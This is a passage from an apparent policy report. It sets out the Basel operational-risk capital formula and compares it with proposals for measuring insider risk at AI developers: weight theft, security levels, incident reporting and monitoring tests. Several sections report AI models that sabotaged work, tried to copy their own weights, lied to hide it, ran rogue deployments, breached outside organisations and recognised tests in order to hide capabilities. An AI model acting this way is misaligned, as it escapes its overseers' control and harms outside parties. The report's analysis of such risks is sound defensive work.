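Here BIC is the business indicator component, e is about 2.718, and LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the last ten years. When LC equals BIC, the bracket equals e and the multiplier is 1. The multiplier is above 1 for banks with heavier losses for their size and below 1 for those with lighter losses.

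Suppose a bank has a business indicator of €10 billion. Its component is 12% of the first €1 billion plus 15% of the remaining €9 billion, or €1.47 billion. If its operational losses average €98 million a year, LC is also €1.47 billion and the multiplier is 1. The bank then discovers that a trader has lost €5 billion. This raises its ten-year average annual loss to €598 million and LC to €8.97 billion, about 6.1 times the component. That ratio raised to the power 0.8 is 4.25. Adding 1.72 gives 5.97, and the natural logarithm of that, about 1.79, is the new multiplier. The charge rises to about €2.63 billion and stays there until the loss drops out of the average after ten years.

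| Average annual losses over ten years | Multiplier | Charge | Charge if the multiplier is fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €0.80 billion | €1.47 billion |
| €49 million | 0.83 | €1.22 billion | €1.47 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion | €1.47 billion |
| €598 million (one €5 billion fraud) | 1.79 | €2.63 billion | €1.47 billion |
| €1,098 million (two such frauds) | 2.16 | €3.17 billion | €1.47 billion |

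Under the 2016 version, the same fraud would have raised the charge from €1.33 billion to €3.41 billion if none of the bank's other losses exceeded €10 million. The final version therefore partly addresses the complaint about instability, by responding less to the kind of loss that drew attention to operational risk.

The last column of the table omits the loss's effect on the indicator. The indicator takes net items at their absolute value, so a large trading loss counts like a large trading profit. If the bank records the fraud in its trading result, and this turns a €1 billion profit into a €4 billion loss, the three-year average rises by €1 billion and the component by €150 million. The increase lasts three years, even where the multiplier is fixed.

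### What the multiplier rewards

For ordinary losses, the multiplier modestly rewards a bank for better control. If the bank in the example cuts its average annual losses from €98 million to €88 million, its charge eventually falls by about €45 million. If capital costs an extra 10% a year, as assumed earlier, the lower charge saves the bank €4.5 million a year on top of the €10 million of avoided losses. Managers can see both figures and check them within a few years.

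The formula rewards better controls against rogue trading only if they reduce a bank's losses. A bank that had no such fraud before it separated its traders from its settlement staff, and has none afterwards, faces the same charge in both periods. The multiplier does make a fraud more expensive, since the extra €1.16 billion of capital costs about €116 million a year, or €1.16 billion over the decade. But that adds less than a quarter to a loss of €5 billion, and shareholders who were not worried about the loss itself are unlikely to be moved by the extra cost.

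The bank's capital requirement rises by €1.16 billion when it records the loss, just when it has €5 billion less capital to meet it. Société Générale had to raise new money within days of discovering its fraud, and under this formula it would have needed more. A loss has no effect on the requirement while it is hidden, because the Basel Committee requires banks to date losses by when they enter the accounts.

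For small banks, those with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, the multiplier is 1 unless the national supervisor allows loss data to count. If the small example bank has an indicator of €6 million, its charge is 12% of that, or €0.72 million, both before and after a trader's hidden loss of €3 million. Barings, which reported capital of about £350 million, would probably have been below the €1 billion threshold.

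The standard has several rules against manipulation. Banks must record losses of €20,000 or more, though supervisors may raise the threshold to €100,000 for larger banks. Banks must also group losses with a common cause into one event. Insurance payments and money recovered from a fraudster reduce the loss only once the bank has received them, so a court order like the one requiring Kerviel to repay €4.9 billion would not have reduced it.

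A bank may ask its supervisor for permission to exclude a loss that is no longer relevant, but exclusions should be rare, and the bank must disclose them. The supervisor has to consider whether the same cause could produce a loss elsewhere in the bank. That test deals with the problem Migueis described, in which banks delete their large losses one by one.

One rule could reward banks with heavy losses for keeping poor records. A bank whose loss records are too poor to use must hold at least the business indicator component, as if its multiplier were 1. This raises the charge for a bank with few losses, but lowers it for one whose multiplier would have been 1.79. Supervisors may set a multiplier above 1 in such cases, but they are not required to.

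### Who counts past losses

The Committee let national supervisors set the multiplier at 1 for every bank. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists the choices:

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do a bank's past losses change its charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes, except at smaller banks on a simplified method |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes, optional for smaller banks |
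| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| South Africa | July 2025 | Yes, for larger banks under the latest proposal |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| India | Not announced | Yes, for larger banks |

The split is odd given the history of rogue trading. If a Swiss bank lost what UBS lost in 2011, its charge would rise for ten years, while a French bank that repeated Société Générale's loss would see almost no change. In South Africa, a summary by the business association BLSA, *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025), describes a charge based on business indicators and historical losses.

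The British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, gave three reasons for fixing the multiplier, according to ORX's summary. The first is that the charge rises more and more slowly as losses grow. In the worked example, a second fraud of €5 billion adds €0.54 billion to the charge, less than half as much as the first. This alone is a weak argument for a charge that does not respond to losses at all, but the regulator prefers to deal with large losses through Pillar 2, where it can demand extra capital after looking at the bank. The second reason is that rare, very large losses are poor predictors of other rare losses. The third is that the formula gives a nine-year-old loss the same weight as last year's, although the bank may have changed its business since.

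Peters and his co-authors unintentionally supply a fourth argument, that a fixed multiplier removes the motive to hide or reclassify losses. Banks must still keep records. Under the Basel standard, a bank with an indicator above €1 billion must publish its annual losses for each of the ten years even where the multiplier is 1, so investors can compare banks' losses.

The drawback of a fixed multiplier is that the charge again depends only on a bank's size and type of business, as it did under the Basic Indicator Approach. A bank could halve or double its losses without changing the charge.

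### Do past losses add information beyond size?

Curti and Migueis found that a bank's past losses help predict its future ones even after accounting for its finances. For ordinary losses, this is evidence against the assumption supervisors make when they fix the multiplier, that past losses are little help in predicting a bank's future risk once its size is known.

The same research, however, found that the number of a bank's past losses predicts its future losses better than their total amount, and the Committee's multiplier uses only the amount. If one bank loses €980 million over ten years in 10,000 losses of €98,000 and another loses the same sum in a single fraud, both get the same multiplier, although the first bank's record is much stronger evidence of weak everyday controls. A multiplier based on the number of losses above a threshold would be more stable and probably more informative,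 but it would give banks a reason to combine small losses into a few large ones.

For rogue trading, the regulator's second reason is hard to answer, because no bank has had enough such frauds for anyone to measure whether one predicts the next. Société Générale moved to tighten its checks soon after its loss, so its charge would have been highest when its traders were most closely watched. But a bank can also fix one desk and leave the same bad habits in place elsewhere. A supervisor who visits the bank can tell these cases apart, which is impossible from a ten-year average of losses.

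### The United States, 2023 to 2026

In the United States, the operational risk charge has affected banks' capital requirements less than its size suggests. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital recalibration*, a law firm's overview, explains that the largest banks calculate their capital twice, once under the standardised approach that applies to banks generally and once under the advanced approaches, which include the AMA, and must use the more demanding result. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, the standardised approach sets the requirement at most of the very largest banks, and it has no operational risk charge. At those banks, a control that reduced the AMA figure would not have lowered the capital requirement, even if the supervisor gave full credit for it.

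In July 2023 American regulators proposed ending the AMA and extending a standardised charge to banks with roughly $100 billion of assets or more. The charge would have depended partly on each bank's losses over ten years. In *Operational Risk-Based Capital Standards*, the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics predicted "very steep" requirements as a result. Banks lobbied hard against the package, which also covered other risks and could have raised required capital by up to 20%. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that left out the adjustment for past losses but required banks to keep descriptions of losses above $20,000.

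On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued new notices that rescinded the 2023 proposal, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a commentary from a think tank that welcomed the change. The new charge would be compulsory only for the largest banks. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) gives the threshold as $700 billion of assets. Any other bank could choose the new rules. The largest banks would calculate their capital once, and the AMA would be abolished. Banks could still use models for market risk, where, as Mondaq notes, frequent data allow them to calibrate the models properly.

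The Federal Reserve's fact sheet, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), describes a charge based on business volume, with reductions for investment management, investment services and treasury services other than lending. It does not list past losses among the factors, but the regulators asked for comments on how to use them. The reductions would remove 70% of those activities' contribution to the indicator. If a bank's indicator is $10 billion and $4 billion of it comes from investment management, the indicator would fall to $7.2 billion. At the Basel rates, with euros read as dollars, the charge would fall from $1.47 billion to $1.05 billion. The reductions partly address Goodhart's earlier worry that an income-based charge would drive asset management out of banks.

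Banks broadly support the package, which would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by about 5%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The changes they still want mostly concern matters other than operational risk, such as capital against unused credit card limits and the surcharge for the most interconnected banks. Better Markets, an advocacy group, has sued the Federal Reserve and Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, accusing her of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to shape the rules. Perera reports in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026) that the Federal Reserve asked the judge in November to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending.

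The Risk Accounting Standards Board supports ending the models but objects that the indicator measures volume and cannot show the state of a bank's controls. Two payment businesses with the same income would face the same charge even if one had ageing systems, manual reconciliations and serious unresolved audit findings. The board wants regulators to try collecting standard data on such conditions, including the results of control tests and the age of unrepaired faults, and to check whether the data predict losses. At first, the data would not affect capital.

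The group has a stake in the idea because its business is developing such measures, but the old cases support it. Internal auditors at both Barings and Société Générale had reported weaknesses before the losses came to light. The proposal's weakness is that banks would fill in the forms themselves, so examiners would still have to verify the answers. Daiwa, for example, gave the Federal Reserve false assurances.

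At the start of December 2026 the United States had no final rule. Bowman told a House of Representatives committee on 1 December that she expected to complete the rules before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports her argument that finishing them would help banks plan their capital. Portfolio reports that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

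## Proposals to measure insider risk at AI developers, compared with the banks' method

No regulator requires AI developers to hold capital against operational risks such as a dishonest employee, and they have no shared database of past losses like the one banks built. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to measure insider risk there. Some rank a developer's defences on a scale or list evidence for a regulator to weigh, while others multiply estimates to get a single figure. Two proposals borrow directly from the Basel rules, but only one would require developers to set money aside.

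### What an insider could do at an AI developer

A rogue trader loses the bank's money, but an insider at an AI developer could do serious harm without costing the company anything at the time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible harms into three groups. An insider could steal the model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. They could sabotage research, for example by corrupting the data or code that trains the next model. Or they could misuse a powerful model directly, perhaps to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

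Employees have better tools for this than outsiders. Developers keep some versions of their models without the usual safety filters, mainly for testing, and staff often use a new model before the public can. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. That model has advanced hacking abilities.

A thief might also want the developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing a year's worth of methods could therefore be equivalent to an about threefold increase in computing power. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are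 also in documents, conversations and researchers' memories.

The best-documented insider theft in the AI industry was of files about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights or training methods. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied the files for about a year from May 2022 while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he escaped detection partly by pasting material into a notes application on his work laptop and saving it as PDF files, and that another employee scanned his badge at an American office while he was in China. Google discovered the copying only in December 2023. Like Kerviel at Société Générale, he used access his employer had given him and knew which checks it ran.

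*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) counts AI systems as insiders too. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues wrote it at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. It defines an insider by authorised access and by actions that cause damage, deliberately or not, and a model can meet both conditions. In tests, models have sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights and lied to hide what they had done, though the paper accepts that behaviour in artificial tests does not show how models will behave in ordinary use. The paper concerns American government agencies and contractors, but developers give their own models similar access to code and training systems.

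In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

### What a clean record can rule out

The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts published in February 2026, found no publicly confirmed theft of a developer's model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. But people outside the developers have leaked weights they were allowed to hold. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating online within about a week. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one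 of Mistral's older models.

A record without thefts says surprisingly little about the risk. Suppose six developers have each held valuable weights for five years, which makes 30 developer-years. If thefts are independent and each developer suffers them at a yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−30r)

This chance is 5% when r is 0.1, so a clean record is good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence, against a rate above about 10% a year, but is compatible with any lower rate. At 10%, the six developers would together average three thefts every five years. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the standard Basel II set for banks' models, the six would need 500 years without a theft.

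The calculation also assumes that a developer always notices a theft. If developers notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 20% a year, and if they notice one in five, it rises to 50%. Undetected theft is a bigger problem at a developer than at a bank. Leeson's losses were discovered because the exchange kept demanding cash until Barings ran out, and a bank that checks its securities can find that some are missing. A developer whose weights have been copied still has the original, and no one demands payment from it. The past rate is also a poor guide to the next few years, since the weights of a 2021 model were far less worth stealing than those of a 2026 model.

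### Security levels

In 2024, RAND researchers defined five security levels for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have added five for methods. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, from amateurs at the first to the most capable states, working on their highest priorities, at the fifth. The researchers ask what protection a company would probably need to keep a particular secret from a particular class of attacker, without estimating how often thefts happen.

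The first two levels for methods are ordinary good practice. The third adds a formal programme against insider threats, rules for classifying information and a divided computer network. The fourth and fifth require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, staff vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. Companies might need a government's help to meet some of these requirements. From the second level up, the main principle is to reduce the number of people who know the whole of a secret.

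The levels are ranks, so level 4 is stricter than level 2, but nobody can say that it halves the risk, and the average of a company's levels would be meaningless. The nearest equivalent in banking is the list of conditions a bank had to meet before it could use the Standardised Approach. An examiner can check whether a developer has an insider-threat programme or a divided network, just as one could have checked whether Barings had separated trading from settlement.

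The levels may also be less useful against insiders than against hackers. The experts RAND researchers consulted rated threats that exploit people and procedures, such as recruitment of staff by spies, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Employees also give secrets away accidentally, in casual talk or at conferences.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send regulators regular reports on internal use, with separate sections for human insiders and for AI systems that misbehave on their own. Each section covers three things:

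- means, or whether the insider could cause the harm, including how much more an internal model helps a would-be attacker than public ones do;
- motive, which for employees includes background checks, past breaches of security rules and the number of people flagged as a concern;
- opportunity, such as how many people can reach the weights, how many can use unfiltered models, and whether one person acting alone can copy them.

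Many of these indicators are counts, but the proposal does not combine them into a score. The developer must instead argue from the evidence that using the model internally is acceptably safe, and must state the strongest arguments against that conclusion. The section on employees would go to the regulator in confidence, because a description of the monitoring could help a thief evade it.

The opportunity indicators would have worked well on the banking cases. Barings' auditors noticed Leeson's double role in 1994 without estimating how likely fraud was. The motive indicators are weaker. The paper treats a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough and deterrence strong, but a company that misses its dishonest employees also flags few. The paper acknowledges that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch, and quotes a February 2026 risk report in which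 Anthropic conceded that defending against sophisticated insiders requires more security than it had achieved.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows the kind of conclusion this method produces. It covers "rogue deployments", sets of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, at four large developers. METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It gave no probability, so two readers could agree with the conclusion while one assumes a 5% chance and the other 50%.

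### Multiplying frequency, probability and harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want an explicit number. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and their method separates how often harm occurs from how large it is, as the loss distribution approach did for banks. The inputs come from experts and public statistics, since there are few records of harm caused with AI. For a deliberate attack, the formula is

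yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers describe a scenario (a type of attacker, target and method) and split the attack into steps. They estimate the risk without AI from past cases. They then choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models, and order its tasks by difficulty. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, discusses them with the others and may revise them. A computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a range for the total risk. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

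The authors have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and the paper mentions insiders only in an example of two ways to take data out of a company, one of which is an insider with a USB stick. But the formula could be applied to the theft of model weights. Suppose 500 employees can access the weights and one in a thousand tries to steal them each year, which makes 0.5 attempts a year. Suppose also that a thief has a 20% chance of copying the files past the company's download limits, and then a 25% chance of getting them out before anyone notices. Each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% chance of success, so there are 0.025 thefts a year, or one every 40 years. If each theft does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $250 million a year.

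Every figure in this example is a guess. If the attempt rate and both chances could each be three times too high or too low, the true rate is somewhere between once in 1,080 years and twice in three years. Errors in different directions partly cancel, though. If the three errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of about seven, which gives a range from once in six years to once in 270. The clean record doesn't narrow the range much. If the true rate is one theft in 40 years, the chance of seeing none in 30 developer-years is 47%, so the record neither supports nor contradicts the estimate.

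The damage is even harder to estimate. A thief who used the model to save on research would do far less harm than one who used it to build a weapon. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably understates the total when a few events cause most of the harm, because the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual outcomes. They recommend modelling these extreme risks separately. Rare, very large losses also made the banks' models unstable, and the banks at least had some recorded losses to fit them to.

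The first application, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), covered nine cyberattack scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues warned in the paper against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Nine security experts worked through one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. For insiders, the least certain quantities would probably again be the number of people who try and the damage they do.

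### Basel-style buffers without money

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows the structure of the Basel rules but replaces capital requirements with restrictions on the models that developers use internally. Three measurements determine how tightly a developer must control each model, just as risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold. The proposal also includes a government office to which developers would report thefts, insider threats and other security failures.

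The first measurement estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power that went into training the model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can affect. Mehta's worked example is an imaginary research agent with 400 users inside a company. It took 3 × 10^26 calculations to train, and its factors are 0.70 and 0.15, so the result is

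3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

This estimate is below 5 × 10^25, where the strictest tier begins. But the rule uses the top of each factor's plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, which gives 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the agent in the strictest tier. Mehta attributes this to the developer's incomplete disclosure of which tools the agent can use, and sees the rule as rewarding openness. By his own figures, though, disclosing the tools would not alone move the agent to a lower tier. Even if full disclosure fixed the first factor at exactly 0.70, the result would be 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.25 = 5.25 × 10^25, which is still in the strictest tier. The developer would also have to narrow the range for the agent's reach.

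The second measurement is the number of hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the experts work for the developer or have only limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
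| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the developer is 412 short. The third measurement is of how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent scores 0.62 where it needs 0.75. As a result, the developer must restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to a code system that feeds live products, freeze the number of users and tools, and submit to an independent evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative.

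This scheme rewards better control more directly than the banks' income formulas did. The national institute would need 1,030 more hours to fill the gap with its present access, but only 412 with full access to the model's internals. A developer that wants to fill the gap quickly therefore has a reason to give outsiders that access. However, it could also fill the gap with 1,373 more hours from its own staff, even if their tests were unimaginative. Mehta suggests discounting repeated tests.

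The factor for independence is more awkward, because it compares a model with the most independent one in the industry. If a rival releases a much more independent model, the research agent's factor might fall from 0.70 to 0.35, which would halve its damage estimate even though the agent had not changed. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry. He also adds a separate rule that tightens all requirements when capabilities advance quickly, which would work against the reduction in the damage estimate.

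Mehta regards manipulation of the measurements as the most important way the scheme could fail, and he takes his remedies from banking. The final Basel III rules keep a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method, whatever result its own models give. Similarly, he would have developers publish both their own damage estimate and one from a standard table, and let outside auditors check the factors. The scheme is also limited because its three measurements cover only the model as a possible insider, so they would hardly change if the company hired a dishonest employee.

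### A reserve of money

One proposal would have developers hold financial reserves against the harm their models could do by pursuing unintended goals. It comes from an online post by a former investment bank trader who now works on explaining AI systems' decisions. The reserve would be a share of the revenue from tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge customers. The post's illustrative figures are 1% to 3% for a specialised model whose outputs can mostly be proved correct, 5% to 10% for a general model that has passed outside tests, and 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can check. A developer with $10 billion of token revenue from models of the last kind would hold $2 billion to $3.5 billion or more.

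The reserve works like the Basic Indicator Approach, which set a bank's capital charge at 15% of its gross income, except that the rate depends on risk. The author expects investors to place a lower value on companies whose models need large reserves, which would push developers towards models they can verify. Critics objected that the worst harms from AI are not financial. The author agreed but replied that money is probably the only lever policymakers have.

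The reserve has a serious gap as protection against insiders, because a model used only internally earns no token revenue and so needs no reserve. Mythos Preview would have needed none during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff could use it, although it was probably among the models most worth stealing.

### Banks and AI developers, point by point

| | Banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What an insider damages | The bank's own money, in most cases | Possibly people and systems outside the company |
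| Repair | Shareholders can put in new capital | Nobody can recall a copied model |
| Records | 1.3 million loss events in one consortium | A few public cases |
| Basis for a formula | Income from audited accounts | Estimates of a model's abilities |
| Pace of change | The same business for years | A new model every few months |
| Tests | Auditors sample past trades | Developers can also test an AI system thousands of times |
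| Supervisors | Can demand capital or restrict business | In the United States, can mostly demand plans and reports |

The second row rules out the first purpose of bank capital for AI developers. More capital would have saved Barings, but money cannot recover stolen model weights or undo an attack carried out with them. A reserve could compensate victims or pay a fine, but Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of a central bank, which can lend freely when buffers fail.

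Capital is also meant to encourage prevention, and this purpose applies more strongly to AI developers than to banks. Goodhart objected to the banks' charge because shareholders and managers already bore the loss. If someone used a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the loss would fall on people with no say in the developer's security, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the theft. A charge could give them more reason, provided that it fell when security improved. But a regulator would find the improvement very hard to confirm. Suppose better controls halve the rate of theft from once in 40 developer-years to once in 80. The chance of a clean record over 30 developer-years rises only from 47% to 69%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that security had improved.

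An AI developer can test the same model many times, which a bank can't do with a trader. The developer can stage situations where the model seems to have an unwatched chance to misbehave and count how often it does, or deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the monitoring catches it. If the monitoring catches 190 of 200 planted attempts, its detection rate is about 95%, give or take three percentage points. Delaney and colleagues and Mehta both rely on tests of this kind. The main weakness of these tests is that models can sometimes recognise them, and may then behave better or hide what they can do.

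The banks' use of loss history is also impractical for AI developers, which change quickly. The Basel multiplier uses average losses over ten years, and in that time a developer would have replaced its models, and probably most of its security, many times.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules, one not yet in force, require developers to report on risks from internal use, but none prescribes a measurement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using the models internally. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains largely the same text. Both laws require developers to follow their own plans and to report on internal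 risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plans' contents.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models promise to protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy or sabotage themselves or other systems. They also tell the EU's AI Office what security measures they take and how they use each model. The underlying AI Act is not explicit about whether it covers internal use.

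Anthropic's six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview could have fallen between two quarterly reports. Delaney and colleagues would therefore also require an updated report within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined the previous safety argument.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, and the European code allows between 2 and 15 days depending on severity. The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the European code sets a five-day deadline for serious security breaches that include the theft of weights. A company in California that caught an employee copying weights before anyone came to harm would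 apparently have no duty to report it, although supervisors trying to learn how thefts happen would want to know.

### What could carry over from banking

Common categories are the easiest part of the banks' method to copy. The Basel Committee's seven types of loss let supervisors compare 119 banks in 2008. Delaney and colleagues' scheme provides a start for AI developers, with six categories that combine two kinds of insider, human and AI, with three kinds of harm. But Delaney and colleagues leave out harm that a model causes because a task is beyond it, while Pistillo and colleagues count mistakes as insider risk. If an agent deletes a database, one company might report misbehaviour and another a software fault, much as banks could record the same fraud as either an operational loss or a bad loan.

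Reports of near misses would be the most valuable addition, because near misses are common enough to count. If a developer recorded 100 breaches of its rules on access to weights in one year and 50 in the next, after tightening its controls, the fall would be very unlikely to be due to chance, provided the breaches were independent. Thefts are so rare that a change in their rate could go undetected for decades. Société Générale had 74 alerts about Kerviel before it had a loss. Nobody has shown how closely minor breaches track thefts at AI developers, so a fall in breaches is only weak evidence that the risk of theft has fallen.

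Developers would also need reasons to report honestly. Banks had a motive to hide losses because reported losses raised the capital they had to hold, and a developer might hide near misses if each one brought new restrictions. Confidential reports that do not feed into any formula would reduce that motive. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations to rank what would most improve AI security. Trusted systems for sharing incidents ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such audits and helped design the study, so the ranking of audits deserves more caution than the ranking of incident sharing.

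Scenarios can be useful to AI developers if they use them to find weak steps. In the example of the 500 employees, the developer might decide that no one person should be able to export the weights, whatever the true chance of an attempt. The banks' scenarios of 2008 identified unauthorised trading as a risk, though they were a poor guide to the size of the worst case. Mehta suggests rehearsing an insider's theft and measuring how long the staff take to notice and respond, which gives a company a figure it can check.

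Anything a developer reports about itself needs outside review, because a company's assurances can be false, as Daiwa's were. Delaney and colleagues recommend that testers play an insider who works with a foreign intelligence service, and that regulators trust written safeguards less after any breach.

Supervisors' add-ons would be the hardest to copy. After National Australia Bank's 2004 loss, its supervisor raised the bank's capital target and restricted its business. Restrictions would suit AI developers better than capital, since a regulator could limit who uses a model until the company fixed a fault. Mehta's buffers are a version of this, but he concedes that neither of the American agencies he would put in charge has the power to demand incident reports or enforce the rules. He proposes a voluntary pilot first.

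### The case for rough numbers

Supporters of estimates know that the figures are poor. Mehta anticipates the objection that his measurements are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance by looking like bank regulation. He replies that they are a starting point for trials that could prove them wrong. Risk-weighted assets are imperfect too, and he thinks an estimate is useful if a company has to make and document it, it leads to definite controls, and outsiders review it. Power's pragmatists held a similar position, valuing a capital figure for the attention it attracted.

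Murray and colleagues make a stronger claim, that errors are easier to find in numerical forecasts than in verbal ones. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks is hard to refute, but a forecast of a tenfold increase is wrong if the damage stays flat. Published figures also let experts see which step they disagree about. They cite aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures which would bring down an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Delaney and colleagues are more wary. They ask developers to state their uncertainty and, where possible, put limits on it, because they think false precision is worse than admitting uncertainty.

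The argument about refutation is sound for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but weaker for the theft of weights, because six developers add only six developer-years of experience a year. An estimate of one theft in 40 years could be badly wrong for decades without anyone knowing. Parts of the estimate are easier to check. A company could stage 100 attempts to copy weights past its download limits. If 20 succeeded, it would know the chance of success to within about eight percentage points and could see whether a new control reduced it. The same tests could measure how often staff notice the files leaving. The company could not learn from staged thefts how many of the 500 employees would attempt a real one.
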